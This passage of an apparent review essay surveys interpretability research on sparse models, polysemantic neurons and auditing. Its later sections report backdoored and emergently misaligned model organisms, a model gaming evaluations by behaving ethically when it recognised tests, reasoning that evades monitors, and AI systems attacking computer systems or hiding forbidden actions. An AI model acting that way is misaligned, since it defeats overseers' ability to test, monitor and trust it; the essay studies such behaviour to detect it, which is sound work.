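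The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list as if it were a simple one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes the model's real method, at least for this task.

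At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with similar overall performance. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but made it less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank its circuits and made it more capable.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this inefficiency arises because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems as unsolved.

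In return, researchers can be sure that few parts of the model interact. A post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives this as the method's main advantage, because a connection that is exactly zero cannot be an interference weight. But neurons with few connections can still have several meanings. Only some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models.

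### Small circuits can mislead

Pruning can find a circuit that performs a task differently from the original model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then tested a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy using about 30 nodes, while choosing "he" or "she" took about 10. Training would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

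Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One was active on men's names in the full model and on women's names in the pruned one. In another test, Drori pruned a model using only sentences about a man and a woman, then tried the resulting circuits on sentences about two people of the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun with an average probability of 81 percent, but many of the circuits chose the wrong one almost every time.

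These failures are evidence against the pruning method, not against weight sparsity. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which Drori suspects would have produced more faithful circuits. Still, the sixteenfold difference depends on pruning, and nobody has shown that it holds with a stricter method.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

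`recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)`

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0002, the recovery is 80 percent. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. The researchers then retested the rule on ten new samples of text.

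| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Weight sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but nine in ten still had none. The true share may be higher, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings such as "a person's name". Weights in dense models also tend to have smaller individual effects, which are harder to measure, but the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size.

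Even if each of a neuron's weights has a clear rule, the neuron may not have a single meaning, because those rules could be unrelated. One neuron that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined fires on numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. That neuron has several closely related inputs and one overall meaning, but they did not check how common such neurons are.

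### Allowing eight active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran the most direct test on neurons. They trained five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In their main model, each MLP layer had 8,192 ReLU neurons and set all but the eight most active to zero on each token, so at least 99.9 percent of its activations were zero.

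They also trained models without the limit, using the same stories, order and random seed. To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini described the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether each of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 neurons.

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
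|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The two models with 8,192 neurons differ only in the limit, so the limit must have caused the increase from 0.667 to 0.866. The researchers also inspected 20 neurons from the sparse model, and each responded to a specific concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

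Adding neurons without limiting their activity helped much less. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause of polysemanticity, one would expect 32 times as many neurons to produce a larger increase than from 0.565 to 0.667. But the extra neurons may have represented additional features.

The score comes from a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues used, and it has the same weaknesses. Those weaknesses also affect the scores of the models without a limit, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

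The limit costs some performance, which extra width can restore. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed

`loss = 1.696 × M^-0.038 × K^-0.015`

where `M` is the number of neurons as a multiple of the model's width and `K` is the number allowed to be active. Reducing `K` from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and 2.3 times as many neurons make up for it. The main sparse model performed about as well as the unrestricted model with 1,024 neurons, so it needed eight times as many. To find the eight most active neurons, the model still has to compute the input sums of all 8,192. Even if it skips the output step for the others, its MLP layers need about four times as many multiplications. This is far cheaper than weight sparsity, though the researchers have shown it only in very small models.

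### Compressing a sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the outputs of a sparse layer with eight times as many. The copy was fairly accurate, and its neurons were highly polysemantic. About 150 neurons in the sparse layer accounted for 80 percent of that layer's activity associated with a typical neuron in the copy. One neuron in the copy responded to words for parts of the body, verbs after "they", continuations of "together" and expressions of time.

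This is good evidence that fitting many specific features into fewer neurons produces polysemantic neurons, as the superposition account predicts. It does not show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary language models arise this way. The copying layer had to reproduce features that another network had already learned, while a small model trained on text can learn broader features or leave rare ones out, as Cammarata found in small image classifiers.

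The way features were grouped also partly fits Cammarata's view. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share neurons in the copy more than those that rarely did. But this can also happen under the superposition account when space is very limited, so the result does not rule out that account.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design, but the router doesn't limit how many neurons are active inside the experts it selects. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that such models would have less superposition. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) supported this prediction with experiments on small artificial networks, in which superposition fell as the router used a smaller share of the experts.

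Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 existing language models. They used Gurnee and colleagues' probes to test how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. For each concept, they took the best result from any layer, or from any expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Single neurons in experts often detected a concept almost perfectly, while those in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense OLMo model with 7 billion. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts on each token, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25 percent.

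The method may favor mixture-of-experts models because the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent to it. The router had already removed many tokens that might have activated a neuron for an unrelated concept, and inneratom-ai's sorting test suggests that this filtering alone can make neurons look selective. The filtering may also have left some experts with an unbalanced test. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens come from LaTeX, a typesetting language, a probe that always predicts "LaTeX" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using the neuron.

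The filtered samples were also small. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so an average expert would receive about 310 of a concept's 5,000 tokens, and only a quarter of those, about 80, were for testing. With thousands of experts tested on so few tokens each, the best score will be higher than the typical score partly by luck. Cammarata found little difference between the two kinds of model when he judged neurons by their main functions. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of routing.

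The evidence that whole experts specialize is stronger. Researchers had disagreed about whether experts handle broad subjects, such as biology, or particular words and symbols. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts and found that most had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing rules from role-playing games. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 at predicting which texts an expert was active on. When the researchers wrote new sentences to match a description, the expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. When they wrote sentences for other experts, the router did not choose it in 80 percent of cases. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also reports fine-grained, interpretable specialization.

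An expert could have a clear task, such as closing brackets, and still use hundreds of polysemantic neurons to do it. Some researchers therefore try to design experts whose individual neurons are also readable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes layers that have many neurons but activate few of them, much like the sparse transformer trained on children's stories.

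### Imposed and spontaneous sparsity

The best-supported way to make neurons less polysemantic is to strictly limit how many can be active at once in a wide layer. A likely reason is that a polysemantic neuron adds unrelated concepts, which other neurons have to cancel. An ordinary layer has hundreds of neurons available for this, but when only eight can be active, each one used for cancelling takes the place of one that could have contributed something useful.

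The limit affects only activation sparsity. The features in the stories are as rare as before, and under the superposition account their rarity still favors sharing neurons. Activation sparsity and feature sparsity can therefore have opposite effects on polysemanticity in the same model.

Sparse activity that develops without an enforced limit does not seem to have the same effect. The unrestricted model with 8,192 neurons also used ReLU, so training could switch its neurons off, and the results from T5 suggest that it switched off many of them. Yet the model scored only 0.667. Ordinary training also produces much less sparsity than the limit does. Even T5 had 2.7 percent of its neurons active on an average token, while the limit allows 0.1 percent. More importantly, ordinary training lets any number of neurons fire together when this lowers the loss, so it does not penalize combinations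 of mixed neurons as the limit does.

The limit might also work less well in larger models. Children's stories contain few rare facts, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to give most useful features their own neuron. Web text mentions millions of people, places and chemicals, and a model trained on it with only eight active neurons per layer would have to share neurons among them or leave many out. The gain from softmax linear units had shrunk to 9 percentage points at 64 layers, and nobody has tested a strict limit at that size.

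## What the answer changes for interpretability and safety

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as three steps: dividing it into parts, working out what each part does, and testing those descriptions. The dispute over neurons concerns the first step. A mistake there affects the other two, because even an accurate description of a part explains little if the model does not use that part as a unit.

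### What each position requires

If most neurons have one main job, researchers can skip most of the work of dividing the model into units to study, because it already comes divided into neurons. Cammarata contrasts observing and experimenting on a network's own neurons and circuits with starting from hypothesized features and training a second model to extract them. Working with neurons involves no reconstruction error, because their contributions add up exactly to the MLP layer's output. Everyone who studies the model also gets the same units. A commenter on Africa's summary of Cammarata's essay (*David Africa's Shortform*, 2026) noted that researchers could now trace circuits without training a set of transcoders.

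Training replacements for parts of a model can take a lot of work. To trace circuits in GPT-2, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced the attention and MLP parts of every layer with transcoders. It used one design to reproduce attention patterns, another for the information attention carries, and a third for the MLP layer. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so this takes at least 36 trained transcoders. The resulting circuits also describe only the transcoders until someone shows that the original model works the same way.

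If unrelated features share neurons, researchers have to separate the features before tracing circuits, because a circuit traced through neurons would connect unrelated computations. They would also need better feature dictionaries, since current ones miss rare features and reconstruct activations imperfectly.

The two approaches may lead to similar conclusions if the features in a dictionary for a single MLP layer usually match individual neurons. According to Africa's summary, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly learned copies of existing neurons. Templeton and colleagues found few close matches in Claude 3 Sonnet, but their dictionary described the residual stream, to which attention and many layers of neurons contribute. Matches are more likely in a dictionary for a single MLP layer.

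Both approaches might need replacing if models do not represent concepts as directions. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, distinguishes a mild version of this problem from a serious one. In the mild version, some features take up several dimensions, as the days of the week might, and most methods can adapt with little change. In the serious version, features do not add and scale as vectors should, and "it's back to the drawing board". This would affect the analysis of neurons too. A neuron would still add a multiple of one fixed vector, but the vector's effect could depend on its strength and on what else was in the residual stream, so a fixed list of promoted words would no longer describe that effect.

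Some interpretability methods don't depend on individual neurons or sparse features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

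### Listing every feature to rule out danger

Researchers became interested in features partly because they wanted to do more than explain particular behaviors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues hoped to find a way to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Ordinary testing cannot provide that confidence because nobody can try every input. With a list of all the model's features, researchers could look for any that might produce deception and draw conclusions about inputs they had never tried. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behavior "even on arbitrary inputs".

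Researchers can show that a model has a dangerous feature by finding one, but to show that it has none, they need a complete list of its features. Even if a dictionary contains 99 percent of a model's features and all of them turn out to be harmless, the missing 1 percent could be much more dangerous, because dictionaries mostly miss rare features, including those that are active only in unusual circumstances.

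It is also hard to know how complete a dictionary is. Bushnaq pointed out that a dictionary with only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. A low reconstruction error therefore cannot show that a dictionary is nearly complete.

Neurons are easy to count, but describing every one does not solve this problem, because a description can leave out some of what a neuron does. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's, yet they include the description of the "John" neuron that leaves out the name. Similarly, someone who knew only the main function of the Colorado neuron in Qwen would not expect it to respond to tornadoes. To rule out danger, researchers would need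 to know every function of every neuron, including any that appear in only one text in a billion. If rare features do share neurons, the neuron descriptions will probably miss the same features that dictionaries miss.

Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, complete descriptions of them would not be enough to prove a model safe, because a model could deceive someone using only neurons with ordinary functions. Some might represent what is true, others what the listener believes, and others which answer the listener would like to hear. None of these would look dangerous in a list, and an honest model needs them too. Researchers would have to examine how the neurons work together. Llama's neurons form about 105 billion pairs, not counting larger groups or the attention layers. The parts of those layers, called attention heads, can also be polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

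### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Neurons can be useful without such a proof. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open models could do jobs that researchers usually give to trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most strongly, automated descriptions of them, and J-lens readings of what they add to the output, so the method needed no labeled examples or further training.

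On one task, detecting harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Both results are plausible if neurons respond to meaning. A keyword search for "poison" flags crime novels and advice for pet owners, whereas a neuron can respond to the context the model has already inferred.

A trained classifier can combine many signals and learn what its users consider harmful, advantages that have little to do with polysemanticity. With enough labeled examples, a classifier that reads a whole layer should rarely do worse than the best single neuron in it, because it could learn to rely on that neuron alone. Single neurons are therefore most useful when there are no labeled examples, as with a new kind of misuse.

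To steer a model, the researchers added a neuron's output vector to the residual stream:

`x' = x + c w`

Here `w` is the neuron's output vector and `c` sets the strength and sign. For the "John" neuron, `c` has to be negative. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the model adds `w` when the context opens the neuron's gate, whereas steering adds the vector regardless of context.

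Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but how impressive this is depends on which method they matched. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, so matching an autoencoder would be a modest achievement.

Successful steering is also limited evidence that a neuron has one meaning, given Hewitt's counterexamples. The evidence is stronger here because Shone and Dunlap chose each neuron from its description and readings instead of searching for a vector with the desired effect. If the readings were misleading, the chosen neurons should often have had other effects. But steering does not test what else might activate the neuron, because the researchers add the vector themselves.

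### Auditing finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find out what finetuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, had changed in a model. They worked with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Some had backdoors, which produce unwanted behavior only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly more generally. A third group had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output that seems unrelated to them.

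For each finetuned model, the researchers compared every neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This is possible because finetuning starts from the original weights, so neuron 2,760 of layer 28 in one model corresponds to neuron 2,760 of layer 28 in the other, whereas two separately trained dictionaries have no such correspondence. Finetuning mostly reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, which suggests that descriptions written for the original model will often apply to the finetuned one. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and the researchers also developed methods that find a trained behavior from the weights alone.

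Reading the weights is particularly useful for finding backdoors. A model with a backdoor may behave normally on every prompt an auditor tries, because the auditor doesn't know the trigger, but the training that created the backdoor must have changed some weights. However, the method needs a clean version of the model for comparison. If a model acquired a dangerous behavior gradually during pretraining, there may be no equally capable earlier version without it.

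Auditors have also succeeded with dictionaries. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25* describes an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden goals. A team with only ordinary access to the model failed. The organizers then compared eight techniques. Searching the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best, although the organizers already knew the answer. This exercise and the tests by Shone and Dunlap used different models and rules, so comparing them cannot show which unit is better for auditing.

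Even if every neuron is readable, auditors may still prefer dictionaries because they leave fewer units to inspect on each token. Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 6,900 neurons per layer on each token, by Szatkowski and colleagues' count. Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 dictionary features active per token at the layer of Claude 3 Sonnet they studied. Der, Kamath and Thompson report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 that, even with dictionaries, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

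Der and colleagues reduced the number of features by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A judge model chose the resulting features as the better description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But they distinguished a turn from nine others with only 74 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words and phrases. Auditors who work with neurons would need a similar way to summarize them.

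Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Most evidence that neurons are readable comes from ordinary text, but many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers occur in unusual situations. testingthewaters objects on these grounds, noting that researchers first studied transformer circuits partly because people keep discovering unexpected abilities in models, some of them harmful, even years after training.

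In one test suggested in the post, a model receives a list of observations from a randomly generated process, whose pattern it could not have memorized, and must predict the next one. Another test uses system prompts and the documents developers write to define a model's character, because later training may give such text special weight.

Larger samples of ordinary text would only partly answer the objection. Suppose a neuron has a harmful function that appears on one token in 100 billion. A sample of 10 billion tokens, the size of the collection that Tigges and colleagues used for comparison, would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If the function needs a secret trigger, that trigger may never appear in ordinary text, however large the sample.

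This objection concerns the evidence, and neurons may be just as readable on unfamiliar text. Some findings should carry over. For example, the "John" neuron adds a multiple of the same vector whether the text is gibberish or the Gospels, although later layers may respond to it differently. Descriptions of what makes a neuron fire are more likely to fail, because they generalize from the texts researchers happened to examine.

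Unfamiliar text could also help decide between the competing explanations of polysemanticity. The superposition account assumes that features sharing a neuron rarely occur together, but gibberish made of words from many subjects would bring them together. Two rare features form only one pair that could interfere, while 20 form 190. Neurons should therefore become much harder to interpret on such text if the superposition account is right, and less so if Cammarata is right that neurons mostly add related meanings. However, strange text could also confuse a model for other reasons.

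A similar concern applies to weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. This supports focusing on strong activations when explaining typical behavior. But the evidence that weak activations matter little is a small average rise in loss, and that average could hide failures on very rare inputs.

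Small effects from many neurons can add up. The rule that Tigges and colleagues used switches off 3,776 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer. If 500 of them each raised a word's score by 0.01, an effect nobody would notice in a single neuron, together they would raise it by 5, which multiplies the word's odds by about 150. If this happened often, removing the weak activations would sharply raise the loss, but if it happened only after a rare trigger, the average loss might not change at all.

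Researchers could test whether an auditor can ignore weak activations by switching those activations off in models with known backdoors and checking whether the triggers still work. If they do, the strong activations are enough to produce the backdoor behavior, and an auditor who looks only at those has a chance of finding it. If a backdoor stops working while the average loss barely changes, functional sparsity measured on ordinary text is a poor guide to what an auditor can ignore.

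### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic developed much of the superposition account and many of the dictionary methods, but its interpretability team no longer focuses on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

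Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the thinking happens internally, monitors have to examine activations directly. Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

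Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It was published about ten months before Cammarata's essay, so the recent argument about neurons cannot have prompted the move.

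Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The team needed one direction that worked, but did not need to know how the model's other concepts were arranged or whether its neurons were polysemantic.

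The change of priorities is therefore weak evidence about whether neurons are polysemantic. Lindsey's reasons concern urgent safety problems and would apply whether or not features shared neurons. The team probably did not expect full decomposition to solve those problems soon, since it would otherwise have had less reason to change course. But that could be because neurons are polysemantic, because current dictionaries are inadequate, or because fully explaining a large model would take too long even if its parts were perfectly readable.

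Despite the change, Anthropic has not given up on dictionaries. In June 2026, Der and colleagues called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for characterizing safety-relevant behavior, such as signs of distress or awareness of being evaluated. Readable neurons could still help with the work Lindsey describes, because after an incident involving a new model, investigators could examine its neurons immediately, without first training a dictionary and finding out what it had missed.
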